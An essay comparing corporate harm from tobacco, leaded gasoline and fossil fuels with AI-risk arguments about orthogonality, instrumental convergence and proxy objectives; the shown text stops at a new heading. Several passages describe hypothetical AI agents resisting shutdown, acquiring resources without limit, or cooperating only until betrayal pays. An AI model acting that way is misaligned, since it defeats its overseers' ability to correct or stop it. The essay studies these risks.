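# Corporate harm from indifference: tobacco, leaded gasoline, fossil fuels and the argument about AI goals

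## The claim, its terms and where the comparison comes from

During the twentieth century, companies that sold cigarettes, leaded gasoline and fossil fuels did harm on a very large scale. Smokers fell ill, lead poisoned workers and bystanders, and the climate began to warm. The companies did this harm while pursuing profit, and they worked to hide or dispute the evidence of it. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite such companies to support the general claim that a capable agent pursuing a narrow goal can do grave harm to people it has nothing against. A cigarette maker, for example, has no reason to want its customers dead, because it loses their business when they die. On this view the harm comes from indifference, meaning roughly that the agent gives the harm no weight in itself when it decides what to do.

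"Agent" is a technical term in this debate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and he applies the term to humans, robots, software and corporations. This definition is broad enough for a company to stand in for a machine. How much can be learned about the machine from the company's record depends on two theses about goals, which philosophers and computer scientists developed with machines in mind.

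### Goals and the two theses

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives the example of a distance runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon. Buying new running shoes and building stamina are instrumental goals, and the runner has no reason to pursue them once they stop helping.

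The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as independent, or orthogonal, axes, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, two people may be equally good at planning, though one devotes her life to famine relief and the other to stamps. Bostrom's own examples are of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The last of these, the "paperclip maximizer", became the standard example in the field.

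The claim depends heavily on what Bostrom means by "intelligence", which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and doesn't include wisdom or decency. He has more than one answer to the objection that a clever enough agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone move nobody to act without some desire, the objection fails. If Hume was wrong, an agent could still have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it could plan flawlessly while lacking whatever faculty lets people grasp moral facts.

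The thesis is only about which agents are possible, and it has small exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. The thesis does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they choose. A claim about possibility needs only one sound example, and corporations are appealing examples partly because, unlike paperclip maximizers, they exist.

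Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals, pursued as means to something else, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone values for its own sake. People with very different ambitions do it because trouble with the tax authorities would get in the way of most of those ambitions. The argument also applies to small final goals. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as the extra checking had no downside for it.

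Bostrom credits the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings the following year, identified a set of "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge, and people do things such as filing taxes without any urge to do them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, explained the reasoning with the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is turned off, so it will rate any action that lets someone turn it off very low, and it will resist. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. The goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts along the way. Omohundro (2016),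 in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed this logic easily, though very smart adults kept arguing against it.

One passage of Omohundro's 2008 talk applies to more than machines. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending money and never ending up better off. Rivals have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses, so economic competition pushes agents to pursue their goals more consistently. Omohundro thought this pressure, which companies face, was weaker than the pressure a self-improving AI would put on itself, because competitors punish only the weaknesses they are exploiting at the time. Bostrom's most extreme prediction, the pursuit of resources without limit, applies only to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that faces others of similar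 power, as companies do, may find further expansion not worthwhile. The two theses therefore give reason to expect a milder version of this behavior from firms than from the machines Bostrom had in mind.

Neither thesis involves hatred. In a much-repeated remark from his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that an AI need neither love nor hate people to destroy them, because their bodies consist of atoms that it could use for something else. In a later exchange, which the economist Caplan (2016) published with his replies, Yudkowsky put this in economic terms. For a paperclip maximizer, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips it could have made instead. Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice". The remark fits companies only loosely,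 since no company treats its victims as raw material. Omohundro's chess robot, which hurts whoever happens to be in the way, is a closer match.

### How corporations entered the argument

The comparison with companies came largely from writers impatient with talk of future machines. In 2013 Tim Maly read a discussion of human extinction that described an AI whose builders press a button each time it answers a question correctly. The AI behaves well for as long as it depends on them. Once it has the power, it kills everyone and arranges for the button to be pressed very fast without them. Maly replied in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* that we already have something like this in the corporation. He granted that profit-seeking firms had added a great deal of value to the world, and said they were also very good at getting what they needed. He suggested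 that perhaps the pursuit of profit had long been close to improving people's lives without being the same thing, and that the two had now diverged. He wanted to turn attention from "the devil we fear" to "the one we face", and he admitted that he had put the thoughts together in haste.

Maly's suggestion has the same structure as a warning in Bostrom's paper. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only decimals of pi and treats people well because cooperation currently yields more decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, it changes course at once. In both cases, good conduct is an instrumental goal and lasts only while it serves the final goal, so fifty years of serving customers well does not show that a firm values their welfare.

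Two science fiction writers took up the comparison in December 2017, within two weeks of each other. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with a scenario from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, in which an AI given the job of picking strawberries covers the whole surface of the Earth with strawberry fields. Ted Chiang had found it odd that a machine so clever could not step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then it struck him that corporations already fail to do this. The people who run them are presumably capable of such "insight", as he calls it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Chiang wrote in order to criticize technology companies. He thought the fear of superintelligent AI sincere but mistaken, a portrait that Silicon Valley had painted of itself, and he was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.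 (The blogger Scott Alexander disputed this reading of the fear.)

In a keynote speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs", a phrase that caught on, and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. He wanted a better account of how the present had gone wrong, and he saw little evidence at the time that self-directed machine intelligence was on its way. He described the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it, as a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of selling cars. He credited regulators with crumple zones and seat belts, but said regulation fails because industries capture the agencies that oversee them and rules arrive years after the technology they were meant for. He also conceded that companies, unlike the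 simple paperclip maximizer, have several aims at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. Boing Boing (2017), reporting on the speech, grouped Stross with Chiang and took both to mean that technology billionaires were projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they nominally run.

Russell, an AI researcher, used the comparison to warn about AI. In a *Financial Times* article by John Thornhill, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he proposed thinking of the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximizing its profit. "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine," he said, and in his view it has outwitted the rest of the human race. He was mainly criticizing the fixed objective. Under what he calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. His chapter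 *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that economists work in the same way when they maximize the profit of corporations. Russell would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so keep checking with them. Thornhill likens this to a carbon tax, which makes a company count a cost that it would otherwise leave to others.

Later writers have mostly borrowed from Stross. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) looked for lessons for regulating AI and added Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, to the fossil-fuel companies. One reason he gave for why the people inside a company so often fail to restrain it is that stock options pay executives and directors for what the company maximizes. By January 2025 the comparison had appeared in writing on education, when Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as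 Paperclip Maximizers*, credited Stross's speech with changing how he thought.

Stross, Russell and O'Reilly disagree about whether profit is a firm's final goal or an instrumental one, though none of them remarks on the disagreement. For Stross it is instrumental. A firm may exist to make electric cars, beer or life insurance policies, but all firms seek revenue because a firm that earns nothing goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. For Russell profit is the final goal, fixed from outside. O'Reilly thinks that profit ought to be instrumental but has become the master objective. The difference determines which thesis a corporate case could support. If Stross is right, the pursuit of revenue by very different firms is itself an example of instrumental convergence. If Russell is right, the firm illustrates orthogonality, because it pursues with great competence a goal that doesn't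 include human welfare, and evidence of convergence has to come from what firms do to protect their profits.

### The three cases

Cigarette makers sold a product that gave their customers lung cancer and other diseases, and for decades they paid to make the link seem uncertain. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley developed tetraethyl lead as a gasoline additive. It went on sale even though, according to Damn Interesting, distinguished scientists had written to warn him against this "creeping and malicious poison". Fossil-fuel companies sold coal, oil and gas, whose carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet, and publicly cast doubt on the science of that warming.

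Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea of an AI that kills without hatred, has also used two of these cases to make a different argument. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses tobacco and leaded gasoline to show how experts deceive themselves. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker himself, lent his authority to the idea that a gene might explain both a taste for tobacco and lung cancer. Midgley got lead poisoning from the substance he insisted was safe. If the people behind a product sincerely thought it was harmless, then at least part of the harm came from error, and their company is a poor model for a machine that fully understands what it is doing and carries on.

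So the cases cannot count for or against the two theses until several questions are answered. What did the companies know, and when? Did they give the harm no weight, or did they weigh it and get it wrong? How does a profit target leave out injuries that everyone involved would call terrible? All three industries fought the evidence against them, which might be the kind of instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom predict, or a habit peculiar to firms that face lawsuits and regulators. It also matters whether any company changed course because it learned of the harm, before a court or a government forced it to. And since companies consist of people, who have consciences and can go to prison, it is unclear how much of their record applies to a machine.

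## What indifference is, and how it differs from malice and ignorance

Indifference to a harm means giving the harm no weight of its own in a decision. Suppose a factory owner scores each option by its expected profit plus *w* times the number of people he expects it to make ill, where *w* is the dollar value he puts on one illness. A positive *w* is malice, because he wants the illnesses for their own sake. A negative *w* is concern, because each illness counts against the option. When *w* is zero, he is indifferent, and the illnesses affect his choice only through their effect on something else he wants, for instance if lawsuits would reduce his profit.

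To the people who fall ill, an owner who doesn't know about the illnesses, or who weighs them against profit, looks the same as an indifferent one. The ignorant owner expects no illnesses, so the second part of the sum is zero regardless of how he would have felt about them. The owner who weighs the illnesses has a negative *w* and goes ahead because the profit is larger than the loss he counts.

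Ordinary usage is looser than the definition by weight. In *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*, Lillehammer counts both failing to notice something and not caring about it as indifference, though he thinks the difference is important. A man may never notice a colleague's pain, or he may observe it coldly, and he knows about the pain only in the second case. Lillehammer calls the lack of a motivating attitude "practical indifference" and the lack of a belief "epistemic indifference". The definition by weight covers only the practical kind. It also leaves out the sense in which a person is indifferent between two options because neither is better. Someone may have no preference between hitting a bus and being hit by one, and still care very much about dying.

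Ignorance can be a symptom of indifference. Lillehammer observes that a person who doesn't care about the environmental effects of oil exploration has less incentive to examine the claim that oil companies are destroying the environment. Evidence that a company did not know about a harm therefore doesn't settle whether it would have cared.

### An invented factory

Motives are hard to observe, but people's responses to prices can reveal them. Suppose that the factory's present process makes 100 people downstream ill each year, and that a clean process would make nobody ill. Three possible owners all know this. The malicious owner counts each illness as a gain of $5,000, or $500,000 a year. The concerned owner counts the same amounts as losses, and the indifferent owner counts the illnesses as neither a gain nor a loss. Whether each owner adopts the clean process depends on its price.

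| Yearly price of the clean process | Malicious owner | Indifferent owner | Concerned owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves $2 million | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Saves $200,000 | Keeps the old process | Switches | Switches |
| Costs $200,000 extra | Keeps the old process | Keeps the old process | Switches |
| Costs $2 million extra | Keeps the old process | Keeps the old process | Keeps the old process |

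The owners behave differently in the middle rows. The malicious owner gives up $200,000 a year to go on making people ill, the concerned owner spends $200,000 a year to stop, and the indifferent owner takes whichever process is cheaper. When the difference is $2 million in either direction, all three choose the cheaper process. So if a company went on selling a very profitable product after learning that it did harm, that decision alone doesn't show whether the company was malicious, indifferent or moderately concerned.

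Suppose 1,000 people fall ill each year instead of 100, while the clean process still costs an extra $2 million. The concerned owner counts the illnesses as a $5 million loss and pays for the clean process, while the indifferent owner carries on as before. An owner's response to information similarly distinguishes indifference from ignorance. An owner who would have cared but didn't know about the illnesses will switch to the clean process after learning of them if the price is low enough, whereas an indifferent owner will not.

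Fines give an indifferent owner a reason to count illnesses as a cost. If the state fines him $3,000 for each of 100 illnesses a year, he stands to lose $300,000, so he will pay $200,000 for the clean process, just as the concerned owner does. But if he can hide the illnesses for $50,000, he will do that instead because it is cheaper. The concerned owner will still pay for the clean process, because hiding the illnesses would leave 100 people sick, which he counts as a loss. Concealment does not prove indifference, however. If the clean process cost an extra $2 million, a concerned owner who put no value on honesty would also hide the illnesses rather than prevent them.

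### Four states of mind in criminal law

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law in the United States, sorts the states of mind behind a harm into four grades. A person acts purposely toward a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls grossly short of what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. Proof of a higher grade satisfies any requirement for a lower one. The word "person" in the code includes corporations where relevant.

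These grades depend on what a person aimed at and believed, so they don't match the scale of weights. The malicious factory owner acts purposely. The indifferent owner and the concerned owner both act knowingly if they keep the old process while practically certain that people will fall ill, even though the indifferent owner gives the illnesses no weight and the concerned owner counts each one as a loss. A finding of knowledge, such as the one a US federal court made against the cigarette companies, therefore rules out ignorance but doesn't by itself show whether a company was indifferent to the harm or cared about it but gave more weight to profit.

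People sometimes deliberately avoid learning a fact. Under the code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. That exception could protect an executive who sincerely thought his product was safe, though he might still be negligent. The US Supreme Court set a stricter test of "willful blindness" in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong maker of home appliances, bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he failed to find the French company's patent.

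The Court held that "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was not enough to show that Pentalpha knew of the patent. A willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions, and eight of the nine justices ruled against it. The usual rationale for the rule is that willfully blind defendants are as culpable as those who know.

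Willful blindness is ambiguous evidence of indifference. An owner who gives illnesses no weight has no reason to avoid learning about them unless the knowledge would hurt him in some other way, such as by exposing him to a lawsuit. Pentalpha had a motive of that kind. But a person with a conscience has a motive too, because once he knows, he must either give up the profit or live with what he has done. Deliberate avoidance shows that someone had a reason not to know, but other evidence is needed to show what the reason was.

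### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

An agent can want to cause harm without malice if the harm is useful. In a standard example, a terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die. The terror bomber need not hate anyone, and he would have no further use for the deaths if the enemy surrendered. Until then, he would pay to cause them, up to their value to the war effort. The price test therefore has to allow for harm as a means and count an agent as malicious only if he would pay for a harm that brings him nothing else.

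Many moral philosophers think the difference between the two bombers matters in itself. Under the doctrine of double effect, which scholars trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense, it is sometimes permissible to cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists the traditional conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm. Plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that agents must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm.

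An indifferent factory owner makes people ill only as a side effect, but the doctrine of double effect does little to excuse him. He gives the illnesses no weight, so he has not weighed them against the benefit, and he won't spend anything to reduce them. He is in much the same position as a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor could not defend himself by saying that he foresaw the death but didn't intend it.

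It can be hard to tell a means from a side effect. For example, a company that wanted people to smoke heavily for forty years may have intended only the smoking, or also the damage that comes with it. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) proposed a version of the doctrine of double effect that avoids this difficulty. He distinguished harm that comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something that serves his purpose, which he called direct agency, from harm to people whom the agent does not use in this way. In direct agency, the harm itself need not be useful to the agent. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify, though not always wrong, because it presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

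Quinn's version divides the victims of the three industries into two groups. A cigarette company needs its customers to smoke, and smoking gives them cancer, so this is direct agency even though the cancer earns the company nothing. The same is true of workers who fell ill making tetraethyl lead. People who breathed the exhaust, or who live with a warmer climate, were harmed as bystanders, like the people downstream of the factory. A machine that took people apart for their atoms, as in Yudkowsky's remark, would be an extreme case of direct agency without malice.

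### The chairman experiment

People blur these distinctions in ordinary speech. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003). Philosophers had been arguing about whether anyone ever brings about a mere side effect intentionally, so Knobe asked passers-by in a public park in Manhattan.

Knobe randomly assigned 78 people to read one of two stories. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and adds that he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The second story is almost identical, but the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about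 that either. Knobe asked the participants whether the chairman had harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and how much blame or praise he deserved on a scale from 0 to 6.

Eighty-two percent of those who read about the harm said the chairman had caused it intentionally, while 77 percent of those who read about the benefit said he had not caused that intentionally. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

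Since people might have special views about corporations and pollution, Knobe ran a second experiment, with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top of it. In one version the order puts the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire and some die, and in the other it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. 77 percent called the harm intentional, and 70 percent said the rescue was not. Across both experiments, subjects gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for the harm and 1.4 points of praise for the benefit. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

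The result has held up well. *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions* reports that, typically, roughly 80 percent of adults in rich Western societies judge the harm intentional and 20 percent judge the benefit intentional. *The Dual Process model* cites replications with other stories, other age groups and people with different personality traits. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern in four- and five-year-olds.

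Researchers disagree about its cause. Knobe suggested that people are readier to blame than to praise, and that this affects how they use the word "intentionally". Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted his finding about how people talk but doubted that it revealed much about the concept of intentional action. Knobe later replied to their objection. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) offered an explanation that doesn't involve moral judgment. Subjects see the environmental damage, but not the environmental benefit, as a cost that the chairman accepts in return for profit, and people think of accepted costs as intentional. In *Norms and the Knobe effect*, Holton (2011) argued that the difference comes from the norm against doing damage. Someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but someone who complies with a norm does so intentionally only if it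 guided them.

Rakoczy and colleagues later concluded that the effect is not specific to moral norms, which favors explanations like Holton's over any that depend on moral blame. *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, also later, reported experiments in which emotion did not account for the influence of moral considerations on readers' answers. This counts against the idea that readers answer as they do simply because they are upset.

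*Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on blame, reports that people are also more likely to say that the chairman who does harm knew about the outcome, decided to bring it about and was in favor of it. His stated attitude is the same in both stories, but readers who learn that he did harm and didn't care tend to see his indifference as closer to malice. Under the *Model Penal Code*, where "intentionally" means purposely, he harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally. When people say that an oil company intentionally warmed the planet, they may mean only that the company knew and carried on.

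### Whether a company can be indifferent

Knobe's chairman is a person, but it's less obvious that a company can have attitudes. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes was "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of talking about its members. If he was right, "the company didn't care" is shorthand for a claim about executives.

Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed the main reply. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) says that an intentional agent needs a representation of how things are, a goal or desire about how they should be, and the capacity to act on that goal in light of that representation. A thermostat meets these conditions minimally, and a well-organized company meets them much more fully. Economists already explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximize expected profit given what they believe about the market.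 List argues that if social scientists cannot explain companies' behavior without treating them as agents, there is good reason, at least provisionally, to think that they are agents.

An account of what every manager and shareholder wanted might not explain the same behavior, although Quinton could answer that it would. List shows why with an example. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that he did the act, that the contract prohibited it and that the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three think he isn't liable. But each condition gets two yes votes, so if the court votes on the conditions separately and draws the conclusion from the results, it will find him liable. In the same way, committees in a company can reach a policy that nobody on them would have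 chosen.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, make a similar point about goals with an imaginary chemicals manufacturer, Acme, that aims to be both profitable and environmentally responsible. Its board members vote from the company's point of view rather than their own, and its employees carry out the policy for their own various reasons. Acme's wanting something doesn't imply that its members want it, or the reverse. The three industries had some worried employees, but that doesn't make the companies concerned. Björnsson and Hess expect that Acme would weaken its environmental commitment if keeping it became very expensive, and would advertise it if it attracted customers. By the price test, that conduct fits a small concern for the environment, but it fits equally well with no concern and an interest in sales.

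A company can meet the definition by weight without having feelings. Its decisions only have to respond to profit and fail to respond to harm. But a thermostat also fails to respond to harm, and nobody blames it, so a lack of concern seems to be a fault only in something capable of concern. LeBar (2019) notes that Björnsson and Hess's position requires a lot, since they must show that the company itself has the relevant capacities, over and above the people in it. Björnsson and Hess argue that if companies can have beliefs and desires at all, they can also have states close enough to guilt and indignation to count. List asks only that a company have procedures for judging whether its choices are right and for acting on those judgments. Whether it has them depends on how people have set it up.

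A company's knowledge raises a similar difficulty. In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blasted two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron ore mine. The shelters, which people had occupied for 46,000 years, were sacred to the traditional owners. Rio Tinto had commissioned a survey that rated the shelters as having the "highest archaeological significance". Schwenkenbecher (2024) uses the case in *Are Corporations Like Psychopaths* to argue that a badly organized company can do wrong without ill intent, because it has the right information but fails to use it well. Such a company is not ignorant in the way an individual can be, but its conduct doesn't establish indifference either, because the information may never have had its proper influence on the decision.

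### Whether indifference excuses

American criminal law gives little support to the idea that a company has even a partial defense if it wished nobody any harm. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s article on homicide, reproduced in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder. Killing someone recklessly is normally manslaughter, a lesser crime, but it becomes murder if done "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life".

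Many moral philosophers agree that indifference can itself be a serious wrong. Lillehammer, in *Who Is My Neighbour*, opens with the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two travelers pass by a man whom robbers have beaten and left on the road. Readers condemn the travelers even though neither wants the man to suffer. T. M. Scanlon, developing an idea of P. F. Strawson's, argued that people rightly adjust their trust and gratitude to what others' conduct reveals about their motives, or "quality of will". *Corporate Moral Credit* extends this to relations with companies. On that view, if people learn that a firm knew it was injuring others and gave the injuries no weight, they have a reason to withdraw trust in addition to the damage it did. Some indifference is appropriate, such as a referee's indifference to which team wins.

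A more serious defense comes from work on psychopathy. Some philosophers hold that psychopaths are less responsible for what they do, because without sympathy, guilt or shame they cannot properly perceive moral reasons. If companies lack these emotions too, perhaps they deserve the same allowance. Schwenkenbecher rejects this conclusion. She thinks companies may have group emotions in the relevant sense, and might be able to respond to moral reasons even without them. She also holds companies responsible for their own decision-making structures, so they cannot use defects they created or left in place as an excuse, whereas a human psychopath did not design his own brain.

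List would put the responsibility partly on the state. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely careless about safety from top to bottom, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List proposes that powerful organizations in high-stakes businesses should be licensed only after showing they have procedures for making moral judgments and acting on them.

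## How a profit target leaves harm out of account

A manager who aims only at profit considers only what the company receives and pays. An injury that changes neither amount doesn't affect the decision, however severe the injury is and however kind the manager is in private life. Economists described this problem long before anyone compared companies with machines.

### Externalities and harm to customers

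An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a sale and is not included in the price. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the English economist Arthur Pigou distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which also includes everyone else's gains and losses. He wrote that industrialists are generally interested only in the private net product. One of his examples was factory smoke, which he described as "a heavy uncharged loss on the community" in a passage quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I*. The smoke damaged other people's buildings and vegetables, and neither the factory nor its customers paid for the damage.

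Harm to the customer is not an externality in this sense, because the customer is party to the sale. A buyer who knows a product will hurt him will pay less for it or not buy it, so the harm reduces the seller's revenue. This protection fails if the buyer doesn't know about the harm or is addicted.

Tobacco mostly harmed its customers, although some of the smoke reached others. The harms from leaded exhaust and carbon dioxide are externalities, and many of the people harmed by carbon dioxide will be born long after the fuel is burned. The workers who made the lead additive are an intermediate case. They had a contract with the company and could in principle have demanded higher pay for dangerous work, but only if they knew how dangerous it was.

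Whether the people harmed had accepted the risk affects what a company can say in its defense. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, a study of chemical pollution by DuPont, Shapira and Zingales (2026) note that one can at least argue that smokers knew the risk and accepted it. People who lived near DuPont's plant made no such choice, because they didn't know the chemical was in their tap water.

### A firm that makes too much

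Suppose a firm can sell as many units as it likes at $100 each. Making *q* units costs *q*²/2 dollars, so each unit costs more than the one before, about $10 for the tenth and $90 for the ninetieth. Each unit also does $40 of harm to people who neither make it nor buy it. The firm's profit is 100*q* − *q*²/2, which is largest at 100 units, where the cost of making one more reaches the $100 price.

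| Units made | Profit | Harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $4,200 | $2,400 | $1,800 |
| 80 | $4,800 | $3,200 | $1,600 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

The best output for everyone together is 60 units, where the cost of one more unit plus the harm it does comes to $100. The last 40 units earn the firm $800 and cost other people $1,600. The table leaves out buyers because they could get the same thing elsewhere for the same price.

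The firm can cause harm without wanting to. If it is indifferent to the harm, it makes 100 units, however large the harm is. It would make 104 if it counted each dollar of harm as a ten-cent gain, and 96 if it counted each dollar as a ten-cent loss.

An indifferent firm also would not buy a filter that prevented all the harm for $1 a unit, even though the filter would reduce its profit by only about $100 and save other people $4,000.

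If the $40 of harm fell on the buyers instead, and they knew about it, they would pay only $60 a unit, and the firm would cut its output to 60 units even if no law required it and the firm didn't care about the harm. If the buyers didn't know, they would still pay $100. A firm that injures its customers therefore loses sales once they learn of the harm, but a firm that injures bystanders can keep its sales even after the bystanders find out, unless they can make it pay for the harm.

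### Variables left out of the objective

Russell makes the general point mathematically in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017). He writes that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

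Spending on the filter is a variable of this kind, and the firm sets it to zero, the lowest possible value. The harm stops at $4,000, short of an extreme, because the firm would lose money on the 101st unit. The word "often" matters because a variable that the objective leaves out goes to an extreme only if moving it further keeps improving something the objective counts.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a target that leaves things out leads to bad outcomes. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so past some point one can rise only if another falls, and each has a minimum level. The person gives a machine a target that depends on only some of the features.

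They first show that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine would not have settled, because it could lower that feature a little, use the freed resources to raise a feature it does count, and get a higher score.

According to the main theorem, under a certain condition, the machine will eventually push the person down to or below any given level of well-being, however miserable, if some omitted feature can fall low enough. The condition is that, for every such level, the states that are both achievable and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, anyone who keeps going in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than the given level. Diminishing returns tend to make this condition hold. As the machine increases one feature, each further increase is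 worth less to the person relative to the resources it takes, so sacrificing everything else for it becomes less and less worthwhile.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a company that recommends content online. The example's four features are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers base their target on revenue and engagement. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two features the designers choose. A long period of improvement is therefore weak evidence that a target is sound, which fits Maly's suggestion that profit and human welfare were closely aligned for a time before they diverged.

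The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when the machine improves things. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the machine's target counts only happiness. The machine ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a slight improvement if the world began with 2 units of each, but a loss if it began with 3 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value that limits how bad things can get, and a target can plainly go wrong even with such a limit. Neth would ask instead whether some omitted feature matters so much that reducing it to its minimum would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained elsewhere.

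Neth also distinguishes two losses from pursuing a target, one relative to the best available result and the other relative to the starting point. For the firm that does $40 of harm a unit, the first loss is $800, but there is no loss of the second kind, because people are $1,000 better off in total than they would be without the firm. At $60 of harm a unit, the firm would still make 100 units, and people would be $1,000 worse off than if it had never existed. Under the theorem, then, a profit target can be imperfect but useful, or it can be ruinous, depending on the size of the harm. The theorem doesn't supply that figure for any real company.

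Ruin is no longer guaranteed if the machine has to hold every omitted feature at its starting level, because then it cannot make gains by sacrificing those features. It is also not guaranteed if the person can keep revising the target to include whatever matters most at the time. Such revision brings steady improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. Neth objects that both remedies require people to keep track of the features they left out because they couldn't measure them.

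### Why the repairs leak

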